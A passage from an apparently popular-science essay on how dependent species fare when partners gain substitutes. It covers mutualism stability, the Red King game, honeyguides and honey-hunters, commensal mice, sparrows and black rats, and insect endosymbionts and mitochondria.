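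Having both the old fungi and a replacement was also less stable than having just one, probably because the two supply similar things and the plant has to feed both. But in some lineages, the plants seem to have lost the fungi before they evolved a replacement. The evolutionary tree also doesn't rule out that some plants switched because their fungi had become harmful.

Arbuscular fungi survived these losses because most plant lineages kept them as partners. Unlike rhizobia, they could not go back to living independently in the soil, because they need a plant to complete their life cycle. A lineage with many partners can lose some of them without disappearing, as long as the same substitute does not reach all of them.

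### How fragile are these partnerships?

The ecologist Megan Frederickson argued in 2017 that mutualisms are much more stable than theory can suggest. In theory, any mutualism can look close to collapse because each side would gain by giving less. But evolutionary trees contain few lineages that have turned from helping their partners to exploiting them, even though experiments often show that a partner becomes less useful, or even harmful, when conditions change.

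Good evidence supports Frederickson's view. Werner and colleagues cite studies in which bacterial lineages rarely stopped being mutualists, and those that did were more likely to return to living independently than to become parasites. *Cheaters must prosper* (2015) reviewed reported cases of cheating and found many poor partners but very little evidence that they reproduced better as a result. A strain that is bad at fixing nitrogen and gains nothing by it does not threaten the partnership in the way that theory describes.

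The Michigan results are harder to reconcile with this view, because the bacteria became markedly less useful within a few decades. But clover and rhizobia still form nodules in that soil, so the partnership has weakened but not ended. The bacteria also changed after people had supplied a substitute, whereas Frederickson's argument is strongest against the idea that mutualisms collapse from cheating alone.

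Cheating seems to be a smaller danger to a useful lineage than replacement. It is reassuring that only about 25 losses occurred in more than 350 million years, but the number is low partly because plants rarely evolve a new way to get nutrients. The Michigan plots, by contrast, received their substitute all at once. A long record of stability is therefore weak evidence of what happens when substitutes arrive much faster than they did in the past.

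### The Red King effect

Even in a lasting partnership, one side may benefit much more than the other. In contests between enemies, such as parasites and their hosts, biologists expect the faster-evolving side to do better. They call this the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who must keep running just to stay in place. Carl Bergstrom and Michael Lachmann argued in *The Red King Effect* (2003) that the opposite can happen in a mutualism, where the slower-evolving species is likely to get the larger share of the benefits.

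Veller, Hayward and colleagues (2017) restate the model as a simple game in *The Red Queen and King in finite populations*. Members of two species meet at random, and each either demands the larger share or concedes it. In each cell below, the first number is the payoff to species 1 and the second is the payoff to species 2.

| | Species 2 concedes | Species 2 demands |
|---|---|---|
| Species 1 demands | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
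| Species 1 concedes | k, k | 1, 2 |

If both sides concede, each gets k, a number between 0 and 2. In each of the two stable arrangements, every member of one species demands and every member of the other concedes, and both species do better than if both had demanded. Their interests conflict only over which species gets the 2.

Let x be the share of species 1 that demands and y the share of species 2 that does. A demanding member of species 1 earns 2(1 − y) on average, and a conceding one earns k(1 − y) + y. Demanding therefore pays better only when

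y < (2 − k) / (3 − k)

The same threshold applies to species 2, with x in place of y. In each species, the more successful behaviour spreads at a speed proportional to both its advantage over the average and the species' rate of evolution.

If k is 1.5, the threshold is one third. When more than a third of each species demands at the start, conceding yields more in both. The faster species adjusts first, and its share of demanders soon falls below a third. Demanding then yields more in the slower species, which ends up with the 2 because it had not yet adapted, while the faster species gets 1. In a book chapter also called *The Red King Effect*, Bergstrom and Lachmann compare this to bargaining, where a party that can't make concessions can often get better terms.

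If fewer than a third of each species demands at the start, the faster species wins because it takes up demanding first. Which species has the advantage overall therefore depends on which starting points are more common. If every combination of x and y is equally likely, the share that demands starts above a third in both species in 4/9 of cases, and below a third in both in 1/9. When one species evolves far faster than the other, the remaining 4/9 divide equally between them, so the slower species gets the larger share from two thirds of all starting points.

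This result requires k to be greater than 1. If k is 0.5, the threshold rises to 0.6, and the slower species gets the larger share from only 40% of starting points. The model also assumes that populations are infinite, that there is no mutation and that only two individuals meet at a time. Later models have relaxed each of these assumptions.

Veller and colleagues modelled finite populations in which mutations occasionally upset a settled arrangement. In the long run, this reversed the earlier results. A species that evolved more slowly because selection on it was weaker or its population was smaller did better when k was small and worse when k was large. When k is large, an arrangement usually ends because the species with the larger share drifts into conceding, which happens more easily under weak selection. Differences in generation time and mutation rate had almost no long-run effect.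 In the simulated populations of 50, the long run began after roughly 1,000 to 10,000 generations. In large populations under strong selection, it could take so long to begin that the earlier results would hold in practice.

The number of individuals in each interaction also affects whether faster or slower evolution wins. *Mutualism and evolutionary multiplayer games* (Gokhale and Traulsen, 2013) showed that faster evolution can win when groups interact, even where slower evolution would win between pairs. *The shift between the Red Queen and the Red King effects* (Gao, Li and Wang, 2015) found that a slow-evolving host tends to do better when one host interacts with many partners, as a legume does with its rhizobia. When many hosts interact with many partners, as plants do with arbuscular fungi, the faster-evolving partners tend to do better. Rewards for cooperation and unequal payoffs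 could also reverse the result.

So the Red King effect is possible but not a general rule, and slow evolution alone does not secure a good share. We can also infer little from it about persistence, because the game above does not let either species leave, while a partner with a substitute can leave.

### Honeyguides and honey-hunters

The greater honeyguide is a bird that works with human partners, who can leave at any time. In parts of Africa, people who want honey attract the bird by shouting, whistling or banging tools against trees. *Safeguarding human–wildlife cooperation* describes how it then approaches with a chattering call and flies towards a bees' nest. The honey-hunters subdue the bees with smoke, cut the nest open and take the honey, and the bird eats the wax they leave behind. The partnership may be hundreds of thousands of years old. The greater honeyguide is the only one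 of Africa's 17 honeyguide species that researchers have confirmed works with people.

Both sides gain from the exchange. Hussein Isack and Heinz-Ulrich Reyer studied Boran honey-hunters in northern Kenya and reported in 1989 that hunters in unfamiliar country took an average of 8.9 hours to find a bees' nest without a honeyguide and 3.2 hours with one. The birds could reach the wax in 96% of these nests only after people had opened them.

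Claire Spottiswoode and colleagues (2016) tested the call that Yao honey-hunters in northern Mozambique use to attract honeyguides, a trill followed by a grunt. They walked through the bush playing recordings of either this call or other human and animal sounds. With the hunters' call, the chance that a honeyguide would guide them was about 66%, compared with 33% for the other sounds, and the chance that they would be shown a nest was 54%, compared with 16%. The birds evidently recognize the call as a sign that someone is ready to open a nest.

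As with legumes and rhizobia, either partner can fail to help the other. People sometimes leave a nest unopened or give the bird no wax, and a bird sometimes stops guiding before it reaches a nest. Some birds also eat wax at nests that other birds found. *Guides and cheats* (Cram, Lloyd-Jones and colleagues, 2023) treats these birds as scroungers and the guides as producers.

According to stories from many honey-hunting cultures, a honeyguide that gets no reward later takes revenge by leading people to a lion, a snake or another dangerous animal. This would be a sanction by the weaker partner. *To Bees or Not to Bees* (2025) collected accounts from 14 cultures of honeyguides leading people to animals other than bees. It concludes that the birds do sometimes do this, but probably not as punishment.

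People can now keep bees in hives and get honey without a honeyguide, or buy sugar instead. In many areas they have largely stopped hunting for wild honey, and fewer people follow the birds.

The change is not uniform. Nhlabatsi, Dlamini and colleagues (2025) interviewed 83 honey-hunters and beekeepers for *Recreational honey-hunting with honeyguides in the Kingdom of Eswatini* and found that honey-hunting with the birds was still common there. But it was mainly a pastime for boys who herd cattle, so such a partnership may depend on whether boys keep herding and still enjoy honey-hunting.

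Without people, the honeyguide would lose access to most of the wax in bees' nests, and its numbers might fall in places, but it could survive because wax only supplements its diet of insects. Rhizobia that can live in soil could also survive without a legume. Bacteria that live permanently inside an insect's cells have no such alternative, so they can go extinct if the partnership ends.

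## Living on leftovers: house mice and house sparrows

A commensal lives on food or shelter that a dominant species, its host, creates as a by-product of other activities. People can replace the honeyguide with a beehive because the bird supplies something they want, but a commensal supplies nothing, so no substitute can make it redundant. The host has no reason to protect it, but may have little reason to remove it either, since hunting down every mouse in a village would take more effort than the lost scraps are worth. House mice, house sparrows and black rats have all lived among people as commensals, and all three have declined when people moved or changed how they lived.

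### Degrees of dependence

Animals that live around people differ in how much they need them. Hulme-Beaman, Dobney and colleagues (2016), in *An Ecological and Evolutionary Framework for Commensalism in Anthropogenic Environments*, list three terms that biologists already used:

- An occasional commensal moves between houses and the outdoors.
- A true commensal lives entirely in houses.
- An obligate commensal can survive in a region only because it is able to live in houses, as black rats do in northern Europe.

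These terms classify animals by where they live, which Hulme-Beaman and colleagues consider a poor guide to what they need. Kestrels roost on buildings but could manage without them. Some brown rats live on farmland but travel three to six kilometres in a night to feed at rubbish dumps. A better measure is how much a population relies on what people provide, which can differ between populations of the same species.

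Fawthrop, Cerca and colleagues, in *Understanding human-commensalism through an ecological and evolutionary framework*, propose two criteria for commensalism. A commensal population would die out or shrink substantially if people took away the resource it uses, while a population that merely takes advantage of people would not. Commensals must also differ genetically from their wild ancestors. Covid-19 restrictions in Singapore came close to testing the first criterion. The number of rock pigeons at open-air food centres fell by more than half, probably because customers were no longer dropping food, although some birds may have moved elsewhere.

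### House mice in the first villages

House mice began living alongside people about 15,000 years ago, some 3,000 years before farming. The Natufians, hunter-gatherers in the Levant, had started to live in permanent settlements, where mice found food waste, small stores of wild grain and shelter. *Origins of house mice in ecological niches created by settled hunter-gatherers* (Weissbrod et al., 2017) examines how house mice fared there against *Mus macedonicus*, a wild mouse with a shorter tail. The two species are hard to tell apart from their remains, so the team compared the outlines of their molars. Scientific American's *Of Mice and Men* reports that the sample contained 372 teeth from five sites, spanning 200,000 years.

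The most informative site was Ain Mallaha in the Jordan Valley. House mice displaced most of the wild mice there while people occupied it heavily, but when people began moving around more, the wild mice returned and the house mice declined. Washington University in St. Louis' *Mouse in the house tells tale of human settlement* describes this second phase as a balance between the species, and links the moves to drought and food shortages. House mice later recovered, making up 80% of the mice in the last Natufian phase, according to Weissbrod in an interview for Gizmodo's *Mice Have Been Mooching off Humans For an Astoundingly Long Time*.

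The balance shifted one way and then back as people's habits changed, which makes coincidence less likely than if house mice had increased only once. The team found a modern parallel in southern Kenya, where Maasai herders are gradually becoming more settled. A long-tailed spiny mouse does better inside their settlements than its short-tailed relative. Nobody knows exactly what gave house mice their advantage indoors. Weissbrod suggests that longer tails made them more agile, and that they may have coped better with stress and eaten a wider range of food.

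A larger survey by some of the same researchers, *Tracking the Near Eastern origins and European dispersal* (Cucchi, Papayianni and colleagues, 2020), supports the link with settlement. It covered 829 mice from 43 archaeological sites. In Natufian times, house mice appeared only in the largest long-term settlements, and smaller sites in the southern Levant had only the wild species. Once people began growing and storing grain, house mice spread through the farming villages of the Near East and reached Cyprus by boat.

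But house mice did not follow the first farmers into Greece. All ten samples from Neolithic mainland Greece contained wild mice, and house mice reached the Aegean only about 4,000 years ago, along with Bronze Age towns and sea trade. Cucchi and colleagues think the earlier villages were too small, lacked communal grain stores and already had native mice. The villages apparently left too little food for house mice to displace the native ones.

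### The mice of St Kilda

St Kilda, a group of islands about 64 kilometres west of the Outer Hebrides in Scotland, once had its own forms of house mouse and field mouse, both larger than their mainland relatives. The last 36 islanders left on 29 August 1930. According to the National Trust for Scotland's *Unique species and wildlife*, the house mouse then died out, while the field mouse still lives there.

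The date of the extinction is uncertain. The University of St Andrews, which holds a specimen, states that the house mice survived for eight years after the evacuation, but other accounts suggest that they disappeared much sooner. In either case, a form that had evolved on the islands over many generations died out less than a decade after the people left.

The house mice may have starved without human food, while the field mice had another source. *Stable isotopes reveal the importance of seabirds and marine foods* used chemical traces in the blood of St Kilda field mice to work out their diet, and found that seabirds made up much of it where most of the birds nest. But house mice can live on such food too. On Southeast Farallon Island, off California, *Population dynamics and resource availability drive seasonal shifts* found that house mice ate mainly plants in spring, and more insects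 and seabirds later in the year.

Competition may explain the difference. The Fair Isle Bird Observatory says the exact causes are unknown, but suggests that field mice may have invaded the house mice's habitat and stopped them from breeding. This would fit the pattern at Ain Mallaha, where wild mice became more common whenever people became less settled. People may therefore have both fed the St Kilda house mouse and protected it from a competitor, by maintaining houses in which it had the advantage. The evidence is too limited to say whether losing the food or the protection mattered more.

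### Sparrows and horses

Unlike the St Kilda mice, which lost their hosts altogether, house sparrows lost much of their food even as their hosts grew in number. In cities that relied on horses, sparrows ate grain spilled from nosebags and undigested seeds in horse droppings. By 1900 they were the most plentiful wild birds in North America, according to the National Wildlife Federation's *Natural Inquiries*, and their numbers fell as horse-drawn vehicles disappeared.

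*The English Sparrow (Passer domesticus) and the Motor Vehicle* (Bergtold, 1921) is an early account of this from Denver. Bergtold estimated that at least 1,000 sparrows had lived around the courthouse fifteen years earlier. On seven visits in October 1919, he saw between 2 and 19. The number of horses recorded in the city fell from 5,904 in 1907 to 3,832 in 1917. Street cleaners with push carts, who collected almost nothing but horse droppings, picked up an estimated 56% less per block in 1919 than in 1911.

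Bergtold also considered other causes. He found no sign of new predators or widespread disease, and there were at least as many nesting sites as before. Denver's human population had grown, which meant more household rubbish, but he thought sparrows made little use of it when they could get grain. He did suspect that motor traffic had made the streets more dangerous for them.

Bergtold's case has weaknesses. The figure of 1,000 birds was an estimate from memory, the 1911 figure for droppings relied on a ratio from later years, and he studied only one city. The evidence from London is no better. In *Decline of the House Sparrow*, Summers-Smith attributes a steep fall in sparrow numbers in Kensington Gardens during the 1920s to the loss of horses, but he has only one count from that period. The explanation is still plausible because sparrows declined in several places as the same food source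 disappeared, and Bergtold saw the greatest losses in the business district, where he thought they lived almost entirely on horse manure.

### Later declines in Britain

British sparrows settled at a lower level after the horses went, then declined again for other reasons. On farmland, their numbers rose until 1979, fell by about 60% by 1995 and then levelled off. Many other farmland birds declined too, and Summers-Smith blames changes in farming. Farmers switched from spring to autumn sowing, used more pesticides and herbicides, and cut grass for silage before it had set seed. They also spilled less grain and stored it more securely to meet European rules. Nicholson similarly observes in *The sad, unheeded message of a vanishing species* that people came to regard spilled grain as waste.

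The decline in towns is harder to explain. By the early 2000s sparrows had almost disappeared from the centres of London, Glasgow, Edinburgh, Dublin and Hamburg, but there had been no comparable fall in Manchester, Berlin or Paris. Suburbs and small towns had lost few birds. Summers-Smith argued that any convincing cause had to account for this difference between town centres and elsewhere, and he used it to judge the main proposals:

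| Proposed cause | Assessment by Summers-Smith |
|---|---|
| Magpies and sparrowhawks | Unlikely, because they increased in both kinds of area |
| Domestic cats | Possible, since prey is scarcer in town centres |
| Competition from pigeons and gulls | Unlikely to differ enough between areas |
| Fewer nesting holes | Possible, because thick suburban hedges offer an alternative |
| Disease | Unlikely, because epidemics are brief and leave corpses |
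| Exhaust from unleaded petrol | Possible, but the evidence is circumstantial |

The petrol hypothesis is the most speculative. Britain introduced unleaded petrol in 1989, shortly before the steepest urban decline, and Summers-Smith suggested that its exhaust might kill the insects that sparrows feed to their chicks. He thought heavier use of diesel could explain why Paris had kept its sparrows, but he had no data on insect numbers in towns. The evidence that chicks were going hungry, whatever the cause, was better. In a Leicester study, 14 broods failed completely in 2002, with most of the chicks dying within days of hatching.

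Sparrows also breed in loose colonies and seem to need the stimulation of neighbours. If a colony becomes too small, its remaining birds may breed less well, a problem ecologists call the Allee effect. A modest loss of food or nesting sites could then leave a whole neighbourhood without sparrows, although Summers-Smith offered this too as an idea to test.

House sparrows are not close to extinction. The Nature Conservancy's *Where Have All the House Sparrows Gone* (2019) reports that their numbers had halved in England but recently stabilized across the United Kingdom. Sparrows have suffered repeated losses as people removed one source of food after another, usually without intending to affect them.

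### Black rats after Rome

Black rats came to temperate Europe as the Roman Empire expanded. Archaeologists have found rat bones from the first to the fifth century throughout the empire but rarely beyond its northern borders, which suggests that the rats needed its dense towns and bulk grain shipments. Rat remains then become scarce in much of western Europe until the ninth century.

A gap in the bones could mean only that archaeologists had found too few sites from that time. Yu, Jamieson and colleagues (2022), in *Palaeogenomic analysis of black rat (Rattus rattus) reveals multiple European introductions*, tested this by sequencing the genomes of 36 ancient rats. In temperate Europe, the Roman and medieval rats belonged to separate genetic groups, so a new population had largely replaced the old one between the sixth and tenth centuries. About 8% of the medieval rats' ancestry came from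 Roman rats in western Europe, which means some of the old population had survived, perhaps in France or the Iberian Peninsula.

The evidence for the decline is strong, but the cause is unclear. The empire's trade network broke down, a plague pandemic began in 541 and the climate cooled at around the same time. Yu and colleagues could not separate their effects. They point out that grain weevils also seem to have vanished from the northern provinces and returned in medieval times. This fits a collapse in the grain trade better than plague, though cooling could also have harmed the weevils.

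Black rats became common again as medieval towns and trade grew, and remained widespread until at least the eighteenth century. They then declined, most likely because brown rats, a newly arrived commensal, outcompeted them for the waste people still produced.

### When can a commensal persist?

A commensal can persist only while the by-product it lives on continues, and that supply can fail even when the host thrives. Denver grew while its sparrows lost their food. Even when food is plentiful overall, a harvest can empty a field in days, and redevelopment can remove a city's food waste and nesting places just as suddenly. Hulme-Beaman and colleagues argue that these swings favour animals that breed quickly, eat many things and can recolonize a place after dying out there. Black rats could return to northern Europe from the south, but the St Kilda house mouse had no other population of its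 kind to replace it.

A commensal must also do little enough harm that people tolerate it. The Maasai herders whom Weissbrod interviewed stored little grain and did not mind their mice, but neighbouring farmers with grain stores wanted to get rid of theirs. Pests eat an average of 5–15% of cereal crops before and after harvest, and rodents spread disease, so many commensals are no longer harmless. People had taken cats to Cyprus by about 11,000 years ago, possibly to control house mice.

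House mice have spread to Africa, Australia and the Americas, as *Genetic structure and demographic history of house mice in western Europe* recounts, despite the costly damage they do. They persist partly because they are hard to eliminate. Their survival therefore depends on how the cost of tolerating them compares with the cost of removing them. A cheaper method of removal could endanger a commensal species even if it became no more harmful.

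Finally, the host must not change the shared environment too much for its own reasons. Sparrows lost food when people switched to cars and farmers sealed their grain stores, though drivers did not intend to harm sparrows and farmers were mainly concerned with other things. Even replacing wood with concrete in buildings shifted the balance between black rats, which climb, brown rats, which burrow, and house mice, which live in crevices.

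A commensal is safer from such changes if it has other ways to live. Barn swallows depend on people's buildings for nest sites but probably not on people for food, since they catch their own insects. Brown rats shelter in sewers, landfills and abandoned buildings and eat many kinds of refuse. Fawthrop and colleagues point out that the number and type of resources a population relies on people for affect whether it shrinks or dies out when it loses them.

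## Living inside another organism: aphid and cicada bacteria

Bacteria that live permanently inside an insect's cells depend on the insect for almost everything and pass directly from mother to offspring, so they cannot replace a lost food source the way a brown rat often can. Biologists call this arrangement endosymbiosis and the bacteria symbionts. *Buchnera* has lived this way in aphids for about 150 million years, while *Hodgkinia* has disappeared from many of its cicada hosts.

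### Amino acids in exchange for sugar

Aphids live on phloem sap, the liquid that carries sugar around a plant. The sap contains very little of the essential amino acids, components of protein that animals need but cannot make. The bacterium *Buchnera* makes them for the aphid. In return it gets sugar, and other amino acids and basic nutrients that, according to *Multimodal dynamic response of the Buchnera aphidicola pLeu plasmid*, it can no longer make.

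The bacteria live in special cells called bacteriocytes. *Cooperation, communication, and co-evolution* explains that these cells sit where the bacteria can move into the aphid's developing eggs or embryos, so young aphids inherit their mother's bacteria. A strain of *Buchnera* that weakens its aphid therefore passes to fewer young aphids, whereas a strain of rhizobia can weaken one legume and still prosper in another.

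Estimates of the age of the partnership between aphids and *Buchnera* bacteria range from 80 million to more than 160 million years. Bennett and Moran (2015), in *Heritable symbiosis*, put it at 150 million and note that *Buchnera* persists in almost all of the 5,000 known aphid species. Cicadas, leafhoppers and other sap-feeding insects have similar bacteria, some of which have passed from mother to offspring for more than 250 million years.

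### How a genome shrinks

*Buchnera* has lost most of the genes that its free-living ancestor must have had. The losses begin because its populations are small. A mother aphid passes only some of her bacteria to each offspring, and the number of bacterial lines that survive depends on the number of insects, which is far smaller than the number of bacteria in soil or water. In a small population, chance can outweigh natural selection, so a slightly faulty gene can spread to every bacterium because the cells that carried it happened to get into the eggs.

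Free-living bacteria can undo some of this damage by taking up DNA from other bacteria. *Buchnera* has no contact with outside bacteria, so it has no source of intact genes, and harmful mutations accumulate in a process called Muller's ratchet. Suppose the healiest bacteria in a population have ten faults each. If by chance none of them reaches the next generation, the healthiest now have eleven, and the population can almost never get back to ten. The genes for repairing DNA are often among those lost, which speeds up the decay of the rest, as *Intracellular Bacterial Symbionts in Corals* explains.

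The host also makes many genes unnecessary. Conditions inside an insect cell are steady, so a bacterium there can lose genes for coping with change without immediate harm. Some aphids live in galls, swellings on a plant that probably provide richer sap, and their *Buchnera* have lost the ability to make some nutrients. In mealybugs and psyllids, two other groups of sap-feeders, the bacteria have lost most of their genes for building a cell envelope, and the insects' own genomes now contain genes for building it. Bennett and Moran think this kind of help explains why symbionts lose many more genes than parasites do. Hosts do not evolve to support a parasite, so it has to keep the genes it needs to maintain itself.

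Losing the envelope may mark a threshold. McCutcheon, Garber and colleagues (2024), in *How do bacterial endosymbionts work with so few genes?*, describe a "tipping point" at which symbionts that can no longer build an envelope have also lost many of the genes they use to make proteins.

Two other bacteria suggest that genome decay depends more on how a bacterium is inherited than on whether it lives inside cells. Earthworms inherit *Verminephrobacter* from both parents. It still takes up foreign DNA, and its genome has not shrunk. Stinkbugs inherit *Ishikawaella* only from their mothers. It lives outside their cells, but its genome has decayed much like that of *Buchnera*.

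### The smallest known bacterial genomes

The extreme cases come from planthoppers, another group of sap-feeding insects. In *Convergent extreme reductive evolution in ancient planthopper symbioses*, Michalik, Franco and colleagues (2026) sequenced DNA from 149 planthopper species and found two strains of the symbiont *Vidania* with the smallest bacterial genomes on record, excluding organelles such as mitochondria. Each genome is about a tenth as long as the smallest one researchers have used to build a bacterium that can grow by itself.

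The table compares them with some larger genomes. *The frontier between cell and organelle* gives the *Buchnera* figures, and *RNA polymerases in strict endosymbiont bacteria with extreme genome reduction* gives the gene counts for *Carsonella* and for *Escherichia coli*, which can live independently. Length is in base pairs, the paired "letters" of DNA.

| Bacterium | Host | Genome length | Genes |
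|---|---|---|---|
| *Escherichia coli* | None needed | Over 4 million | About 4,500 |
| *Buchnera* (a very reduced strain) | Cedar aphid | 422,000 | 362 |
| *Carsonella* | Psyllids | 160,000 | About 150 |
| *Vidania* | *Malenia bosnica* | 52,460 | 62 |
| *Vidania* | *Saccharosydne* | 50,141 | 68 |

The counts for *Buchnera* and *Vidania* include only genes that code for proteins, and for *Vidania* only those whose function the team could identify.

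*Vidania* and a second symbiont, *Sulcia*, have evolved alongside planthoppers for about 263 million years. The ancestral *Vidania* had at least 169 identifiable genes, including genes for making seven amino acids. Neither bacterium is known to have gained a gene since then. Most strains lost genes gradually, but a few lost dozens on a single branch of the evolutionary tree. In four of the five lineages with the largest losses, *Sulcia* had disappeared.

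The two strains with the smallest genomes now make only phenylalanine, which insects use to harden and darken their outer covering. Their genomes shrank independently but kept nearly the same genes, so they may be close to the smallest possible for *Vidania*.

Michalik and colleagues think such large losses happen when another microbe supplies the same nutrients or when the insect's diet changes. *Contrasting Genomic Trajectories of Bartonellaceae Symbionts of Planthoppers* also found that the old symbionts had often decayed in planthoppers that had acquired a new bacterium, *Tokpelaia*. This resembles what happened to rhizobia in fertilized soil. But the planthopper evidence is correlational, and in several species the team found no other microbe with the missing genes.

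Genome decay can also nearly stop. *Stable nutritional endosymbiosis across cryptic diversity of a leafhopper species complex* reports that two leafhopper symbionts have kept the same genes in the same order across different hosts, although one of the genomes has only about 106,000 base pairs. Once all the remaining genes are essential, an insect whose bacteria lose one is unlikely to leave offspring.

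### Why neither side can easily leave

A bacterium with a few hundred genes cannot go back to living in soil. Bennett and Moran argue that the host becomes trapped too, and they call the process an "evolutionary rabbit hole". If aphids always carry *Buchnera*, mutations that would harm an aphid without it can spread. When aphids lose their *Buchnera* to antibiotics or heat, the females produce few or no young, even on a diet with enough nutrients. Aphids evidently now need the bacteria for reproduction as well as food.

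This sort of dependence can develop even if the host never gained anything. Sullivan (2017), in *Wolbachia, bottled water, and the dark side of symbiosis*, describes symbionts that became part of their hosts' basic processes and so created a new need. The bacterium *Wolbachia*, for example, often spreads by manipulating insects' reproduction at the host's expense, but Bennett and Moran note that hosts can come to depend on it too.

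The host also has to live with its symbiont's weaknesses. Heat can kill symbionts at temperatures their hosts would survive, which limits where carpenter ants can live and may do the same for aphids. Aphids have lost many of their genes for fighting bacteria, perhaps because this made it easier to house *Buchnera*, and are now vulnerable to some infections. As the symbiont decays, the host evolves ways to compensate, which allows the symbiont to decay further.

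Aphids and their *Buchnera* bacteria also don't always have the same interests. A *Buchnera* mutant that divided faster but made fewer amino acids could become more common within one aphid, even though aphids full of such mutants would have fewer young. Legumes use sanctions against unproductive bacteria, but as of 2015 nobody had found an equivalent in insects.

A few hosts may have stopped needing symbionts. Some leafhoppers seem to have lost theirs after switching from sap to the contents of leaf cells. More often, an insect acquires a new symbiont that supplements or replaces the old one. In the cedar aphid, a second bacterium makes several amino acids that *Buchnera* no longer can. Weevils acquired a symbiont called *Nardonella* about 125 million years ago, and several weevil lineages have since replaced it. The new symbiont then starts to lose genes in the same way. The existing symbiont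 is in the weaker position because the host usually needs a symbiont, but not necessarily that one.

### How *Hodgkinia* lost its place

Many cicadas have two symbionts. *Sulcia* makes most of the essential amino acids, and *Hodgkinia* makes two others, histidine and methionine, along with two vitamins. Cicadas need both sets because they feed on xylem sap, which carries water up from a plant's roots and contains very few nutrients.

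In some cicadas, *Hodgkinia* has split into several kinds of cell, each with only part of the original genome, so the insect needs all of them. National Geographic reports that researchers found 17 separate circles of *Hodgkinia* DNA in one cicada, at least four of them in different cells, and one researcher guessed that the true number was between 20 and 50. Cicadas with a split *Hodgkinia* put many more of its cells into each egg, presumably because an egg that missed one kind would lack some nutrients. *Hodgkinia* has become a greater burden on the insect without becoming more useful. A small genome does not make such splitting inevitable. Campbell, Łukasik and colleagues (2017) point out that *Sulcia*, which lives in the same insects, has remained stable.

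*Recurrent symbiont recruitment from fungal parasites in cicadas* (Matsuura, Moriyama and colleagues, 2018) looked for both symbionts in 219 cicadas from 24 Japanese species. All 24 species had *Sulcia*, but only nine had *Hodgkinia*. The other 15 had yeast-like fungi, which mothers also pass on through their eggs. By comparing evolutionary trees, the team estimated that fungi had replaced *Hodgkinia* at least three times, and that new fungi had later replaced earlier ones at least three times. *A Study on Symbiotic Systems of Cicadas* later found that the trees of the fungi and their hosts mostly don't match, as expected after repeated replacement.

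The fungi's closest relatives are *Ophiocordyceps*, parasites that kill cicadas. Young cicadas spend years underground, where they probably encounter these parasites often. Matsuura and colleagues suggest that some strains became mild enough to live in a cicada without killing it. The team could grow one of the fungi outside its host, perhaps because it had become a symbiont only recently. This fungus has about 7,000 genes, including those for making all the amino acids, so it could easily supply the two that *Hodgkinia* provides.

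It is not clear whether *Hodgkinia* broke down before the fungi arrived or because of them. No cicada in the sample had both, so the team could not see a replacement in progress. *Hodgkinia* appeared fragmented in all six Japanese species in which the team sequenced it, which suggests that it can break down first. But a new fungus could also have made *Hodgkinia*'s remaining genes unnecessary. Either way, *Hodgkinia* survives because it lives in many cicada species and the fungi have not reached all of them.

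### Mitochondria

Mitochondria are the most successful symbionts and the least independent. Almost all animal, plant and fungal cells contain them. Their ancestor was an alphaproteobacterium, from a large group of bacteria that also includes *Wolbachia*, and it began living inside another cell well over a billion years ago. The biologist Lynn Margulis revived the idea that mitochondria descend from bacteria in 1967, decades after others had proposed it.

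Human mitochondrial DNA has only 13 protein-coding genes. The genes for the mitochondrion's other proteins are in the cell's nucleus, and the cell makes those proteins and imports them into the mitochondrion. Mitochondria, in turn, produce most of the cell's ATP, the molecule that powers much of its activity. Organs such as the brain and heart need far more energy than their cells could produce any other way, so humans cannot live without mitochondria. *Endosymbiosis* (2022) notes that, with a few exceptions, hosts and mitochondria depend completely on each other.

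Yet mitochondria have not decayed as insect symbionts have, and Bennett and Moran offer two reasons. In animals, the cells that give rise to eggs tend to eliminate mitochondria with harmful mutations. The genes that control mitochondrial copying have also moved to the nucleus, so mitochondria have less opportunity to evolve faster copying at the host's expense. Mitochondria may therefore be more secure partly because they no longer control their own reproduction.

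### Do both partners gain?

Biologists often describe these relationships as mutualisms, but Patrick Keeling and John McCutcheon argued in 2017 that in endosymbiosis the host often exploits the symbiont. On this view, a host can feed a bacterium, limit its growth and take what it makes, gaining a great deal whether or not the bacterium benefits. The bacterium may be unable to survive elsewhere, but that dependence isn't evidence that it benefits.

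Researchers can test this directly only if the symbiont can still live alone, as can the algae inside *Paramecium bursaria*, one of the species Gause grew. *Shining a Light on Exploitative Host Control in a Photosynthetic Endosymbiosis* (Lowe, Minter and colleagues, 2016) found that the algae were a burden to the host in dim light and a benefit in bright light. The algae did worse inside the host than alone at every light level. The paper concluded that the partnership was stable because the host exploited the algae, not because both benefited.

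Few other studies have measured how symbiosis affects the symbiont. Garcia and Gerardo (2014), in *The symbiont side of symbiosis*, reviewed the benefits that microbes supposedly get from living in a host. Living in a host did not always protect microbes from competitors and predators. Some symbionts received food, but researchers had not always shown that these symbionts reproduced more as a result.

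*Buchnera* provides the best case for the view that both sides gain. *Symbiosis is woman* calls its association with the aphid "finely balanced", since each partner supplies what the other lacks. *Buchnera* can reach new hosts only through the aphid's young, so its reproductive success depends on the aphid's. Some *Buchnera* also carry extra copies of genes for certain essential amino acids. This looks like an adaptation that helps the host, which makes sense if the bacterium benefits when the aphid does well.

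Symbionts could also exploit their hosts. Lynch, Joshi and González-Casanova (2026), in *Coevolution of Codependent Hosts and Symbionts*, modelled partners that cannot live apart and found that evolution usually favours exploitative symbionts, particularly if each host cell contains many symbionts. The host also evolves to extract more from the symbiont, often producing a stalemate.

Part of the disagreement is about what to compare the symbiont with. A *Buchnera* cell is better off inside an aphid than outside one, where it would die. It is much harder to tell whether the lineage has done better than if its ancestor had never entered an insect. *Buchnera* has had a steady food supply and spread with the aphids, but relatives such as *E. coli* have also survived, and they have thousands more genes. There is strong evidence that *Buchnera* shares an interest in its host's survival, but no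 good evidence that the two benefit equally. The same uncertainty applies to the origin of mitochondria, which *Endosymbiosis before eukaryotes* describes as more likely to have begun with exploitation than with mutual benefit.

### A lineage with no way back

*Buchnera* descends from a bacterium that once lived outside insects, and that lineage survives. But it has lost the genes it would need to live outside insects again and has no way to get them back.

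Michalik and colleagues describe four possible futures for a symbiont in this position. Its genome could stabilize at a small size, as the genomes of animal mitochondria have. It could keep decaying until its host dies out with it, which may be where *Hodgkinia* is heading in periodical cicadas. The host could change its diet and stop needing the symbiont, or a more capable microbe could replace it. The symbiont's lineage lasts only in the first case, and whether it lasts depends largely on what the host eats and which other microbes the host acquires.

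## Being bred: cattle and horses

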